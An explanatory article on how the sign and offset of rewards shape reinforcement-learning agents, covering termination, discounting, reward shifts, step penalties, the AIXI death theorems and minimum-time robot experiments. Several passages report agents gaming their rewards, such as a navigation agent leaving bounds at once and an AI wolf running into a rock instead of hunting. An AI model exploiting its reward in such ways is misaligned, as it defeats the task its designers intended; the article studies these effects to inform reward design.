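# Rewarding success and penalising failure in reinforcement learning: how the sign of the reward shapes what agents do

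## What are rewards, episodes and termination?

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns by trial and error. After each action, the program receives a number called a reward, and over many attempts it shifts towards behaviour that earns a higher total. The method grew out of dynamic programming, a technique for planning sequences of decisions that Richard Bellman introduced in the 1950s. It shares that root with control theory, the engineering discipline behind autopilots and industrial regulators. A designer specifies the task almost entirely through rewards, so what the program learns depends heavily on which outcomes earn a positive number, a negative number or zero.

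Suppose a wheeled robot must cross a room to a door without falling down an open stairwell. The robot's control program is the agent. The state is the situation in which the agent has to choose, which here is the square floor tile the robot is on. An action is a move to a neighbouring tile. After each action the agent receives a reward, a number that the designer has assigned to that move. The policy is the agent's rule for choosing actions, such as "take the shortest route to the door" or "take the shortest route that stays clear of the stairwell".

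Suppose the designer charges the robot 1 for every move (a reward of −1), adds 10 to the move that reaches the door, and takes off a further 10 for a move that ends in the stairwell. The shortest route takes four moves. An episode is one attempt at the task, from a starting state until it ends, and the return is the sum of the rewards over the episode. The sum usually includes a discount factor, a number γ between 0 and 1 by which each further step of delay multiplies a reward. For an episode of T steps with rewards R₁ to R_T, the return is

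G = R₁ + γR₂ + γ²R₃ + … + γ^(T−1)R_T

With γ = 0.9, a successful four-move crossing works out as follows.

| Move | Reward | Discount | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −1 | 1 | −1 |
| 2 | −1 | 0.9 | −0.9 |
| 3 | −1 | 0.81 | −0.81 |
| 4 (reaches the door) | −1 + 10 = 9 | 0.729 | 6.561 |
| Return | | | 3.851 |

Working backwards gives the same figure, because the return from any point equals the next reward plus γ times the return from the point after it. The return is 9 one move from the door, −1 + 0.9 × 9 = 7.1 two moves away, 5.39 three moves away, and 3.851 at the start. Many learning algorithms rely on this recursion to improve their estimate for one state using their estimate for the next.

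If the floor is slippery, the robot's return is uncertain. Suppose that on the second move of the short route, which runs along the edge of the stairwell, the wheels slide one time in ten and the robot falls. A fall gives a return of −1 + 0.9 × (−11) = −10.9. The value of the starting state under this policy is the expected return, 0.9 × 3.851 + 0.1 × (−10.9), or about 2.38. A six-move detour with no risk has a value of about 1.22, so the short route is better until the chance of a slide reaches about 18 per cent. The Q-value of an action in a state is the expected return from taking that action and following the policy afterwards. An optimal policy has the highest expected return.

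Murphy (2024) explains in *Reinforcement Learning* that the discount factor γ keeps the return finite when a task has no end, provided γ is below 1 and the rewards are bounded, and that it favours reaching a goal sooner. With γ = 0.99, a final reward of 1 is worth 0.86 after 15 steps and 0.84 after 17. At γ = 0, the agent considers only the next reward. Murphy adds that discounting by γ amounts to assuming a chance of 1 − γ that the interaction will stop at the next step. An agent that acts every tenth of a second with γ = 0.95 is in effect planning about two seconds ahead. Georgiev, Timperi and colleagues (2026), in *Relating Reinforcement Learning to Dynamic Programming-Based Planning*, regard discounting as a mathematical convenience with little physical meaning in robotics, and they prove that it can make a policy that never reaches the goal optimal.

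### Episodes and how they end

Crossing the room is an episodic task because each attempt has a natural end, after which someone puts the robot back on its starting tile and the next attempt begins. Episodes can vary in length. Murphy's example is a conversation with a chatbot, which may be short or long depending on both parties.

A continuing task is not divided into episodes. *An Empirical Study of Deep Reinforcement Learning in Continuing Tasks* (Wan, Korenkevych and Zhu, 2025) gives inventory management and content recommendation as examples, since nobody can reset a market or an audience. The sum of rewards may grow without limit, so designers either discount future rewards or have the agent maximise its average reward per step. Some tasks can be treated as either kind. For example, a house-cleaning robot caught in cables might ask its owner to carry it back to the charging dock, and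 the designer can treat that rescue as the end of an episode or as an event that carries a penalty within a continuing task.

Episodes stop through either termination or truncation. *Gymnasium* (Towers, Kwiatkowski and colleagues, 2024), which describes an open-source library that gives training environments a standard form, sets out this distinction, and most current software follows it. Termination is part of the task and depends on the state, as when a robot reaches the door or falls. The agent can earn no more reward after it. Truncation is imposed from outside the task, usually by a time limit, and doesn't indicate how well the agent was doing. One practical reason for a time limit, mentioned in the Farama Foundation's *Gymnasium Terminated Truncated Step API*, is that an agent might otherwise wander in circles forever.

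Termination and truncation require different calculations. Suppose a training time limit stops the robot after its third move, one tile short of the door, and the last reward was −1. If the learning algorithm treats the stop as a termination, it counts no future reward and values the third move at −1. If it treats the stop as a truncation, it adds the discounted value of the tile where the robot was standing, so the move is worth −1 + 0.9 × 9 = 7.1. In practice the agent has only an estimate of that 9, but using the estimate is better than wrongly assuming zero. *rl-triton* (2026), a library of fast routines for this kind of calculation, uses zero after termination and a supplied estimate after truncation. Older software often reported both endings with the same signal, and programs that confuse them learn wrong values.

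A time limit can also be part of the task, in which case reaching it counts as termination. *Time Limits in Reinforcement Learning* (Pardo, Tavakoli and colleagues, 2017) gives an example in which an agent can stay where it is for a reward of 0, or jump into a trap for a reward of 1 and then receive -1 on every remaining step. With a fixed number of steps, the best plan is to wait and jump on the last one, when no penalties can follow. To do this, the agent must know how much time remains, so Pardo and colleagues include the remaining time in the state. Towers and colleagues make a similar point about a motor race. If the finish line ends the task, it does not matter that the car would have crashed just beyond it, but if the race stops there because of a time limit on training, the agent should drive as though more laps were coming.

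### Why the end of an episode pays zero

The usual convention treats termination as entry into an absorbing state, which the agent can never leave and where every reward is zero. A robot that has reached the door keeps receiving zeros, which add nothing to the return, so a single formula covers short episodes, long ones and tasks that never end. In practice, the agent starts another episode instead. *Unifying task specification in reinforcement learning* (2016) describes this as "teleporting" the agent to a start state, and proposes replacing the absorbing state with a discount factor that can vary from one transition to the next. Setting the discount to zero on the final transition has the same effect, since no later reward counts towards the return.

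An agent that can end its episode can always choose to receive zero reward per step from then on, so whether it should continue depends on how the rewards for continuing compare with zero. Suppose the robot has no goal reward or failure penalty, only a reward of −1 per move, with no discounting. Crossing the room now returns −4. Rolling into the stairwell on the second move returns −2, which is better because the fall ends the episode before more penalties accumulate. If the robot instead receives +1 per move, reaching the door or falling down the stairwell stops the rewards, and the best policy is to keep driving around the floor. As Wan and colleagues note, adding the same constant to every reward can therefore change an episodic task into a different one.

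Experiments by Wan and colleagues give some idea of how much the convention matters. They trained simulated walking robots on two versions of the same tasks. In the episodic version, rewards stopped counting once the robot was about to fall. In the continuing version, the robot received a penalty of 10 for the near-fall and went back to a starting position, and later rewards still counted. They then ran both sets of policies for 10,000 steps in the continuing version. With Soft Actor-Critic, a common algorithm, the humanoid robot trained on the episodic version needed 1.4 resets on average, while the one trained on the continuing version needed about 164. The second humanoid nevertheless earned more reward per step, 8.0 against 6.2. An ordinary step in this task gives a high reward, so a robot loses far more when a near-fall ends all later rewards than when it takes a penalty of 10 and starts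 again. Episodic training therefore produces a more cautious walker. Most of the other pairings of robot and algorithm showed the same pattern.

### Costs and rewards

Control engineers work on much the same problems with the sign reversed. *Reinforcement Learning and Optimal Control* (Bertsekas, 2019) defines the objective as minimising a total cost, which is the sum of a cost at each stage and a terminal cost. In one example, a material passes through a series of ovens. The cost at each oven is the square of the heat energy it uses, and the terminal cost is proportional to the squared gap between the final temperature and the target. A reinforcement-learning researcher would negate these costs and maximise their sum. *Feature-Based Aggregation and Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2018) includes a short dictionary of the two fields' terms, in which a reward is the opposite of a cost and maximising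 the value function means minimising the cost function.

Translating between rewards and costs is exact as long as the sign and the direction of optimisation change together. Georgiev and colleagues prove this for any objective that is linear in the sequence of step costs, which includes plain sums, discounted sums, long-run averages and the expected values of all of these. The proof takes one step. Multiplying an inequality by −1 reverses it, so the policy with the smallest total cost is the policy with the largest total reward. For the robot, a successful crossing has a discounted cost of −3.851 and a fall has a cost of 10.9, so the crossing is still the better outcome, by the same margin as with rewards.

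Control and reinforcement learning do differ in their conventions. Vernade, Eberhard and colleagues (2026) observe in *Foundations of Reinforcement Learning and Control* that control problems usually aim at a target state with zero cost and assume positive costs everywhere else. Georgiev and colleagues set up their planning problems in a similar way, and allow the agent to stop at zero cost only in a goal state. Under those rules the lowest possible cost is zero, and the agent can achieve it only by succeeding. Reinforcement-learning tasks often end on failure too, so the agent can also stop at zero cost by failing. An engineer who reuses a cost function from control in reinforcement learning therefore also has to keep the rule about where the agent may stop, or the best policy may change even though the costs have not.

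### The four ingredients of a task reward

Most rewards for tasks with a success and a failure combine some of the following:

- **Goal reward:** a positive reward that the agent receives once, on completing the task, such as the robot's 10 for reaching the door.
- **Step penalty:** a small negative reward on every step, such as the robot's −1 per move.
- **Survival bonus:** a small positive reward on every step until termination, common in simulated walking tasks, where it pays the robot for staying upright.
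- **Failure penalty:** a negative reward that the agent receives once, when it fails, such as the robot's −10 for the stairwell.

Pardo and colleagues used a small grid with a goal in one corner that gave a reward of 50 and a goal in the opposite corner that gave 20. Each move gave a reward of −1, standing still gave 0, and the episode ended after three steps or when the agent reached a goal. An agent that starts within three moves of a goal should go there. From anywhere else it should stand still, because it can't reach a goal in time and any move would bring its total reward below zero.

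## When does adding the same number to every reward change what is best?

A reward shift adds one constant, c, to the reward of every step. An episode of T steps then contains the constant T times, each time multiplied by that step's discount, so the return changes from G to

G′ = G + c + γc + γ²c + … + γ^(T−1)c = G + c(1 − γ^T)/(1 − γ)

The short form on the right is the usual sum of a geometric series. Without discounting, the addition is simply cT.

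In a continuing task, T is infinite and γ^T shrinks to zero, so every policy gains the same amount, c/(1 − γ), and their ranking doesn't change. With γ = 0.99 and c = 1, for example, every policy gains 100. The ranking also stays the same when the agent maximises its average reward per step, because every policy's average rises by c, and in episodic tasks where every episode lasts equally long whatever the agent does, such as a quiz with twenty questions.

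But in most episodic tasks, the agent's choices affect T. With the same γ and c, the shift adds 9.6 to the return of a 10-step episode and 63.4 to that of a 100-step episode. A positive c therefore rewards the agent for longer episodes, and a negative c penalises it for them. When episode length is random and there is no discounting, the shift adds c times the expected number of steps to the expected return.

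The same formula also splits into two terms:

c(1 − γ^T)/(1 − γ) = c/(1 − γ) − γ^T × c/(1 − γ)

The term c/(1 − γ) is the same for every policy. The rest equals the contribution of a single reward of −c/(1 − γ) received one step after the episode ends. With γ = 0.99, subtracting 1 from every reward in effect adds a reward of 100 for ending the episode, whether by success or by failure. Adding 1 to every reward in effect adds a penalty of 100 for ending it.

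Adding a constant c to every reward can change which policy is best because, in practice, designers add c only to the steps the agent takes and leave the rewards after termination at zero. If they also added c to the rewards of the absorbing state, every episode would gain c/(1 − γ) regardless of its length, and the best policy would stay the same. Multiplying every reward by the same positive number never changes which policy is best, because it leaves the rewards after termination at zero and scales every return equally.

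### A goal, a pit and the option of waiting

Suppose an agent has three plans and there is no discounting. It can walk to a goal 8 steps away, which gives a reward of 10. It can jump into a pit 2 steps away, which gives a reward of −1. Or it can wait until the task ends after 100 steps and receive 0. Adding c to the reward at every step changes the returns to 10 + 8c for the goal, −1 + 2c for the pit and 100c for waiting.

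| c | Goal | Pit | Waiting | Best plan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −2 | −6 | −5 | −200 | Pit |
| −1 | 2 | −3 | −100 | Goal |
| 0 | 10 | −1 | 0 | Goal |
| 0.1 | 10.8 | −0.8 | 10 | Goal |
| 0.2 | 11.6 | −0.6 | 20 | Waiting |
| 1 | 18 | 1 | 100 | Waiting |

The goal beats the pit when 10 + 8c > −1 + 2c, so c must be above −11/6, or about −1.83. It beats waiting when 10 + 8c > 100c, so c must be below 10/92, or about 0.11. Between those two values, the best plan is the one the designer intended, although a shift can still affect how quickly an agent learns it.

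Each limit is a difference in total reward divided by a difference in episode length. Reaching the goal earns 11 more than falling into the pit and takes 6 steps longer, so the goal remains better than the pit as long as the added penalty is less than 11/6 per step. Waiting earns 10 less than reaching the goal and lasts 92 steps longer, so a bonus of 10/92 per step makes the two equal. The range extends further below zero than above it because an agent can usually lengthen an episode by far more than it can shorten it. If the agent could wait for 1,000 steps, the upper limit would fall to about 0.01, and if it could wait forever, any positive shift would make waiting best.

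Discounting weakens this last result. If γ = 0.99 and the goal and pit rewards arrive on the last step of their plans, the goal is best for c between about −1.80 and 0.17. Even if the agent can wait forever, the goal stays best up to about c = 0.10, because the discounted bonuses for waiting add up to at most 100c.

Raising c, the number added to every reward, never makes the best plan shorter. It adds more to a long plan's total than to a short one's, so a long plan that is already better stays better. When c is very negative, the agent takes whichever plan ends soonest, and when c is very large, it takes whichever lasts longest, regardless of what the plan achieves along the way.

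### The textbook grid

The best-known illustration adds random movement and comes from *Making Complex Decisions*, a chapter in the third edition of Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig's textbook *Artificial Intelligence: A Modern Approach*. An agent starts in the bottom left corner of a grid four squares wide and three high. An exit in the top right corner gives a reward of +1, an exit directly below it gives −1, and a wall fills the second square of the middle row. Each move goes in the intended direction with probability 0.8 and slips to each side with probability 0.1. An agent that bumps into a wall stays where it is.

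Every ordinary square gives a step reward, −0.04 in the basic version, and there is no discounting. Reaching the +1 exit after ten steps therefore gives a return of 0.6. The two shortest routes to that exit take five moves. One goes up the left side and along the top. The other goes along the bottom and up the third column, right beside the −1 exit.

Russell and Norvig keep the two exit rewards fixed and vary the step reward. This is equivalent to adding the same number to every reward, because every finished episode collects exactly one exit reward. The optimal policy changes as follows.

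| Step reward | What the optimal policy does |
|---|---|
| −1.6284 or lower | Heads for the nearest exit, even if it pays −1 |
| −0.4278 to −0.0850 | Takes the shortest route to +1 and accepts the risk of slipping into −1 |
| −0.04 | Goes the long way round from the third square of the bottom row, with a little risk left |
| −0.0221 to 0 | Takes no risk at all, even if it has to push against walls |
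| Above 0 | Stays away from both exits forever |

The list has gaps because the chapter leaves six more policies, for ranges in between, as an exercise. With a step reward of −1.6284 or lower, the agent in the starting corner heads along the bottom row, because the −1 exit is four moves away and the +1 exit is five. The two extra points from the +1 exit no longer make up for the additional step penalties expected on the way there.

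Simple arithmetic reproduces the figure of −0.0221. If the agent tries to move left from the bottom right corner, directly below the −1 exit, it succeeds eight times in ten, slips up into the exit one time in ten, and bumps into the bottom wall and tries again one time in ten. Counting the retries, it ends up in the −1 exit one time in nine and takes about 1.1 moves on average to leave the corner. If it pushes down against the wall instead, it never slips upwards. It slides left one time in ten and otherwise stays put, so leaving takes ten moves on average.

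Playing safe thus takes about 8.9 extra moves but removes a one-in-nine chance of falling into the −1 exit. Let V be the value of the square to the left and p the size of the step penalty. The two methods are equally good when 8.9p = (V + 1)/9, or p = (V + 1)/80. An agent that takes no risks needs about 10.3 steps to reach the +1 exit from that square, so V = 1 − 10.3p. Solving the two equations gives p = 0.0221. The same calculation for the square to the left of the −1 exit gives p = 0.0274. For step penalties between these two values, the optimal policy plays safe beside the −1 exit and takes a chance below it.

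Gao (2021), whose lecture notes *Markov Decision Processes, Part 1* show these policies square by square, concludes that the policy becomes more conservative as conditions improve. The rule about length from the previous example explains why. Cautious policies take more steps on this grid, so a higher step reward raises their return more than that of riskier policies.

Once the step reward is positive, the agent does best by never exiting, because its total reward is then infinite. It can move freely everywhere except in the three squares next to the exits, where it must choose moves that avoid them. A bonus of 0.0001 has the same effect as a bonus of 1, because this version has no limit on how long the agent can stay. With a discount factor of γ = 0.99, staying forever would be worth 100 times the step reward, which exceeds the +1 from the good exit only if the step reward is above 0.01.

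### An ideal agent that can die

In both examples, an agent ends its episode badly because it would lose more reward by continuing. Martin, Everitt and Hutter (2016), in *Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, proved a general version of this for idealised agents. They studied AIXI, a mathematical definition of an agent that could learn to act well in any environment a computer can simulate. AIXI considers all such environments, gives more weight to the simpler ones, and chooses the action with the highest expected return.

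Before each action, AIXI's model assigns a probability to everything the agent might observe next. These probabilities can add up to less than 1, for technical reasons to do with programs that never halt. Martin and colleagues interpret the shortfall as the probability of death, after which the agent receives no observations or rewards and takes no actions. If an action can lead to two observations, with probabilities of 0.6 and 0.3, the remaining 0.1 is the probability that the agent dies.

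They then prove that dying in this sense is equivalent to entering an absorbing state with zero reward. The proof constructs a second environment in which the missing 10 per cent goes to a special death observation, which repeats forever and gives zero reward. A policy's value is a sum of rewards weighted by their probabilities, and the second environment adds only terms with zero reward, so every policy has the same value in both environments. An agent of this kind therefore values death at zero, even though its model doesn't explicitly assign death a reward.

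Martin and colleagues first prove their theorems about sign for an agent that knows exactly how its environment works. They assume that the agent always has at least one action with a nonzero value, which excludes situations where no choice makes any difference. An action that is certain to kill the agent at once has a value of zero. If rewards are never negative, some other action must have a positive value, so the agent never chooses certain death. If all rewards are negative, every action that might keep the agent alive has a negative value, so the agent chooses certain death whenever it can. This second result requires strictly negative rewards, because an agent that could live on at zero reward would be indifferent between living and dying.

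Death is therefore the worst possible outcome for an agent with rewards between 0 and 1. Subtracting 1 from every reward moves the range to between −1 and 0 and makes death the best outcome. A designer can fix this by adding an explicit death state to the model and choosing its reward. If that state gives −1 per step, subtracting 1 from every other reward leaves the policies in their original order.

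These theorems cover only deaths that are certain and immediate. An agent with non-negative rewards may still risk death. If a safe action has a value of 0.3, and a risky one kills the agent half the time but has a value of 0.9 if it survives, the risky action is better because its expected value is 0.45. When some rewards are positive and others negative, neither theorem applies, and whether survival is better than death depends on whether the expected future is worth more or less than zero.

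No computer can run AIXI exactly, and Martin and colleagues warn that agents people actually build may behave differently. This warning applies less to the theorems about sign, because their proofs need only an agent that maximises expected return and an ending that counts as zero, both of which are standard in ordinary reinforcement learning. A trained agent may fall short of the maximum, in which case the theorems describe what its training favours rather than what it will do.

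Assuming that the agent knows its environment is a more serious idealisation. An agent that has to learn how dangerous the world is never observes its own death. Suppose AIXI starts out thinking it equally likely that each step carries a 10 per cent risk of death and that there is no risk at all. After it survives 20 steps, the probability it assigns to the dangerous hypothesis has fallen from 50 per cent to about 11 per cent, even if that hypothesis is true. Martin and colleagues prove that, under mild conditions, AIXI's estimate of the risk along the path it actually follows tends to zero whatever the real risk is. It can still hold a correct belief about a danger it has never tried, such as jumping off a cliff. Ordinary training mostly avoids this problem because the program keeps what it has learned between episodes, so it can learn from thousands of endings.

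The paper also tentatively suggests a safety use for negative rewards. A designer could give them to a powerful agent so that, once it could destroy itself, it would do so instead of making itself more intelligent. The paper notes that a suicidal agent would also be a hazard, since someone would have to provide a safe way for it to end. The theorems don't show how to do that. An agent that gains by ending its episode has no reason to choose an ending that spares its surroundings, unless the rewards distinguish between endings.

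### When waiting looks as good as stopping

On the textbook grid, an agent can be sure of reaching the +1 exit eventually if it avoids all risk of the −1 exit. When the step reward is exactly zero, every ordinary square therefore has a value of 1, and any move that can't end in the −1 exit looks as good as any other, including a move into a wall. But an agent that makes only such moves may never reach an exit, and then it earns nothing.

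A smaller example isolates the problem. An agent can stop and receive 1, or wait, receive 0 and face the same choice again. There is no discounting. The optimal value V must satisfy the equation

V = max(1, 0 + V)

where 1 is the return from stopping and 0 + V is the return from waiting once and then acting optimally. The true value is 1, and at V = 1 the two options tie. Waiting is therefore a best choice at every step, as judged by the equation, but an agent that makes this choice every time has a return of 0. The equation doesn't even settle the value, since V = 5 satisfies it too. A planning program that starts with an estimate of 5 and updates it with this equation will stay at 5.

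Mathematicians worked out in the 1960s when such equations can be trusted, and the answer depends on the sign of the rewards. Positive dynamic programming covers undiscounted tasks with no rewards below zero, while negative dynamic programming covers those with none above zero, which in practice means minimising costs. *Dynamic Programming and Gambling Models* (Ross, 1972) gives short proofs of the main theorem in each field. Ross credits the positive theorem to David Blackwell (1967) and the negative one to Strauch's *Negative dynamic programming* (1966).

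The theorems concern using the equation to check a finished policy and to build one. To check a policy, we compute its value in every state and see whether those values satisfy the equation. To build one, we start from the optimal values and pick a best action in every state.

| | Checking a finished policy | Building a policy from the optimal values |
|---|---|---|
| No reward below zero | Always works (Blackwell) | Can fail |
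| No reward above zero | Can fail | Always works (Strauch) |

The choice between stopping for a reward of 1 and waiting for a reward of 0 belongs in the top row. Building a policy by picking a best action at each step can fail here, because waiting forever uses only best actions but has a value of 0. Checking that value against the equation reveals the mistake, since 0 would have to equal max(1, 0), which is 1.

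With costs, a bad policy can pass the check. Ross shows this with an example in which stopping costs 1 and waiting costs nothing, so the best policy is to wait forever. The policy of stopping at once has a value of −1. Waiting one step and then stopping also returns −1, so no single change improves the policy, and its value satisfies the optimality equation. The agent avoids the cost only by never stopping. Building a policy from the optimal value does work here, because that value is 0 and stopping returns −1, so the agent chooses to wait.

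The reason is the effect of rewards far in the future. If a policy passes the check, doing something else for n steps and then returning to the policy can't be an improvement. If no reward is negative, whatever the agent collects after those n steps is worth at least zero, so leaving it out can't make the alternative look better. The policy therefore does at least as well as the first n steps of any other policy, for every n, and must be optimal. With negative rewards, the part left out could be below zero, as it is for the agent that puts off a reward of −1, and the argument fails. Building a policy from optimal values goes wrong for the opposite reason. At every step, the agent can count on a reward that it hasn't yet collected, and it may put off collecting it forever.

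Strauch devised a case in which no optimal policy exists. In state i, the agent can stop and receive a reward of 1 − 1/i, or move on to state i + 1 with no reward. Stopping earns 0.9 in state 10 and 0.99 in state 100. The agent can always earn slightly more by stopping one state later, but if it never stops, it earns nothing.

Ross applies Blackwell's check to a gambler who wants to reach a target fortune before going broke and may bet any whole number of dollars up to their current fortune. The reward is 1 for reaching the target and 0 otherwise, so the expected return equals the probability of success. If each bet has at most an even chance of winning, the best policy is bold play, which means betting everything, or just enough to reach the target if that is less. Dubins and Savage had already proved this by showing that the values of bold play satisfy the equation.

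In the casino example, too, a small shift can reverse the result. Take a gambler with 5 dollars, a target of 10 and a 45 per cent chance of winning each bet. Bold play stakes all 5 dollars on a single bet and succeeds 45 per cent of the time. Timid play, betting one dollar at a time, succeeds only about 27 per cent of the time, by the formula Ross gives, but lasts about 23 bets on average. A bonus of 0.0082 per bet, less than a hundredth of the prize, makes timid play as good as bold play, and any larger bonus makes it better.

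If an agent can stop for a reward of 1 or wait for a reward of 0, adding any nonzero c to every reward breaks the tie between stopping now and stopping later. If c is −0.01, stopping now gives 0.99, while waiting once and then stopping gives 0.98. If c is +0.01, stopping now gives 1.01, and each wait earns another 0.01, without end. Discounting also breaks the tie, in favour of stopping now. Ross shows that a firm limit on the number of steps also makes the check reliable for tasks with negative rewards, because the agent can no longer put off a negative reward forever.

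## Does charging an agent for every step make it finish?

With a goal reward and no discounting, an agent has no reason to hurry, because it gets the same return whether it arrives early or late. A designer who wants it to finish quickly can discount the goal reward, so that it shrinks with every step of delay, or replace the goal reward with −1 on every step until the agent reaches the goal. In this second setup, called a minimum-time task, the return is minus the number of steps, so the fastest route has the highest return.

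The table compares a 10-step route with a 50-step route. The goal reward is 1 and arrives on the last step.

| Reward | Return, 10 steps | Return, 50 steps | Gain from saving one step, 10-step route | Gain from saving one step, 50-step route |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goal reward, no discounting | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Goal reward, γ = 0.99 | 0.914 | 0.611 | 0.0092 | 0.0062 |
| Goal reward, γ = 0.9 | 0.387 | 0.0057 | 0.043 | 0.0006 |
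| −1 per step, no discounting | −10 | −50 | 1 | 1 |

A discounted goal reward gives an agent the strongest incentive to save a step when it is already close to the goal. With γ = 0.9, saving a step increases the return about 68 times as much on the 10-step route as on the 50-step route. With −1 per step and no discounting, a wasted step lowers the return by 1 wherever it happens.

A step penalty and discounting can also favour different routes when the travel time is uncertain. Suppose one route always takes 29 steps, and another takes 10 or 50 with equal probability, for an average of 30. With −1 per step, the steady route is better by 1 on average. With a goal reward of 1 discounted at 0.99 per step, the steady route is worth 0.755 and the uncertain one 0.762, because arriving 20 steps earlier than average adds more value than arriving 20 steps later removes.

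Much of this difference disappears if the designer discounts the step penalties too. With γ = 0.99, −1 on every step ranks policies in the same order as a reward of 100 for ending the episode, as the previous section showed. If the episode ends only when the agent reaches the goal, the step penalty is equivalent to a larger goal reward. Both rewards then have the same optimal policies, and under both the incentive to hurry weakens with distance from the goal. In *Designing Rewards for Fast Learning*, Sowerby, Zhou and Littman (2022) calculated the gap in value between the best action and the next best in a corridor of 60 squares with γ = 0.95. The gap was about 0.0024 with a goal reward and 0.0485 with −1 per step. The second is about 20 times the first, as the equivalence predicts, since 1/(1 − 0.95) is 20. The choice of reward can still affect how a new agent explores and how fast it learns.

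Discounting can therefore create time pressure without the designer noticing. *Q-Learning Lab* (Jueng, 2026) describes a teaching program in which an agent crosses a small grid to reach a goal with a reward of 10, with a penalty of 0.1 per step. The lesson plan has students remove the step penalty to see the agent stop hurrying. But with the program's default γ of 0.95, the shortest route of eight steps remains optimal without the penalty, because two extra steps would reduce the discounted goal reward from 6.98 to 6.30.

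Step penalties are still common. *Less Effort, Shorter Proofs* (2026) trains an agent to find proofs about security protocols and gives it a base reward of −1 per proof step, following Google DeepMind's theorem prover AlphaProof. A search that loops accumulates a large negative return, so the agent has a reason to finish the proof as well as to keep it short.

### Minimum-time rewards on simulated and real robots

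Many roboticists avoid minimum-time rewards because a reward of −1 on every step gives the agent no hint about which way to go. They prefer dense rewards, which change from step to step as the robot gets closer to the goal. Vasan, Wang and colleagues tested whether this preference is justified in *Revisiting Sparse Rewards for Goal-Reaching Reinforcement Learning* (2024). Their main simulated task was Reacher, in which a two-jointed arm moves its fingertip to a randomly placed target on a flat surface. The easy and hard versions differ in target size.

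They trained agents with three rewards:

- **Guiding reward:** minus the distance to the target on each step outside it, and +1 on each step inside it, for 1,000 steps.
- **Contact reward:** +1 on each step inside the target and 0 elsewhere, also for 1,000 steps.
- **Minimum-time reward:** −1 on every step until the fingertip reaches the target and almost stops, which ends the episode.

The minimum-time version also had a time limit, but running out of time did not end the episode, so the agent could not escape the step penalties by timing out. Instead, the arm moved to a new starting position, the target stayed where it was, and the agent received an extra penalty for the reset. Suppose the limit is 100 steps, each step gives a reward of −1, and each reset gives −20. An agent that times out three times and then succeeds in 25 steps has a return of 3 × (−120) − 25 = −385.

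Vasan and colleagues trained 30 agents per reward with Soft Actor-Critic, using the same settings for all of them. Agents with the guiding reward learned fastest, while those with the minimum-time reward learned more slowly and less evenly. But once trained, the minimum-time policies reached the target about three times as fast on the easy version and twice as fast on the hard one. They also stayed inside the target longer, although their training episodes had ended on arrival. When scored with the guiding reward, they matched the agents trained on it in the easy version and beat them in the hard one.

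This result is surprising, because the contact reward also favours speed. An arm that reaches the target after T steps and stays there collects roughly 1,000 − T, which ranks routes in the same order as the per-step penalty's total of −T. The slower arms had therefore failed to find the best policy for their own reward, possibly because an arm that arrives after 100 steps spends the other 900 on the target, so most of its experience has little to do with getting there. The experiment changed both the reward and how episodes ended, so it can't show which produced the gain. The agents were also trained with discounting (γ = 0.99), although Vasan and colleagues reported undiscounted returns.

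### Predicting success from early hits

An agent that never reaches the goal receives −1 at every step, so its rewards don't distinguish good attempts from bad ones. Vasan and colleagues therefore looked for an early sign of whether training would work. They let an untrained agent move at random for 20,000 steps under different time limits and counted how often it hit the target under each. In simulation, on Reacher and a ball-in-cup task, agents learned better with the time limits that had produced more of these early hits.

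A longer time limit gives the agent more time in each attempt, but also leaves it stuck for longer when an attempt goes badly. In trials with a real Franka arm, the untrained arm averaged 7.8 hits in 20,000 steps with a limit of 750 steps, and 12.6 with a limit of 75. Yet at least 22 per cent of its attempts must have succeeded under the long limit, and fewer than 5 per cent under the short one. The number of hits in a given number of steps, which Vasan and colleagues used, is therefore a different measure from the share of attempts that succeed.

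Their rule of thumb is an average of at least 10 hits per 20,000 steps. The agent learns from random batches of 256 past steps, so at that rate about one batch in eight contains an arrival at the goal. They then applied the rule to four real robots, which had to learn from camera images without earlier training.

| Robot | What ends the episode | Time limit (steps) | Early hits per 20,000 steps | Training steps |
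|---|---|---|---|---|
| Franka arm | A bean bag fills over 12% of the wrist camera's image | 75, 150 or 750 | 12.6, 13.0 or 7.8 | 60,000 |
| UR5 industrial arm | A red target on a screen fills over 1.5% of the image | 150 | 14.4 | 100,000 |
| Create mobile robot | A green sticky note fills at least 20% of the image | 333 | 18.8 | 100,000 |
| Vector, a small wheeled robot | The symbol on its charger is centred and fills about 25% of the image | 300 | 11 | 160,000 |

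All four robots learned their tasks, with five training runs each. Vector acts only ten times a second, so its training took about 4.4 hours. The others needed about 1.25 hours or less, not counting resets and battery charging. On the two arms, Vasan and colleagues also compared the minimum-time policies with policies trained on a guiding reward. The minimum-time policies were only marginally faster, so the large speed advantage in simulation did not carry over to the robots, but they again stayed on target longer.

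The robot trials support the rule's predictions of success, but they are weaker evidence about what happens below 10 hits, because Vasan and colleagues looked for time limits that would meet that threshold. In a separate demonstration on the two arms, they started with an easier definition of success and tightened it during training to speed up learning and make the final policy more robust.

### When failure also ends the episode

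In all these tasks, only success ends the step penalties. If a crash or a fall also ends them, the agent can reduce its total penalty by failing early. *When a Robot is More Capable than a Human* (2025) gives this as one reason not to add a time penalty to a reward learned from demonstrations. A time penalty also may not make the agent succeed sooner. In the paper's maze test, episodes averaged 112 steps without one, and 112, 111 and 119 steps with penalties of 0.001, 0.01 and 0.1.

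*Addressing reward bias in Adversarial Imitation Learning with neutral reward functions* (2020) compares always-positive, always-negative and mixed rewards for agents learning to imitate demonstrations in small grid worlds. Negative rewards worked well where completing the task was the only way to end the episode. In worlds with several endings, they led to shorter episodes than mixed rewards but also a lower success rate, so a short episode does not necessarily mean that the agent completed the task.

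Irpan (2018) recounts a story he heard from a colleague about an agent that was learning to navigate a room. Walking out of bounds ended the episode without a penalty. Positive reward was hard to find and negative reward was plentiful, so the agent learned to leave at once.

### The wolf that ran into a rock

*The AI Wolf Refuses to Play the Game*, an issue of ChinAI, Jeff Ding's newsletter of translations from Chinese, describes a simple computer game in which an AI wolf hunts sheep. The wolf received +10 for catching a sheep, −1 for running into a rock and −0.1 for every second that passed. After 20,000 rounds of training, it was getting worse at catching sheep. It had learned that it would lose fewer points by running into the rock, which killed it, than by chasing sheep and failing. The story went viral in China, where many people compared the wolf to young workers who had given up on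 overtime and promotion.

Whether the wolf was making a mistake depends on how well it could hunt. Suppose there is no discounting, the episode ends with the first catch, and the rock is always two seconds away. Running straight into the rock then returns −1 − 0.2 = −1.2. Catching a sheep after t seconds returns 10 − 0.1t, which is more than −1.2 if t is below 112, so a wolf that is certain to catch a sheep should be willing to chase it for almost two minutes.

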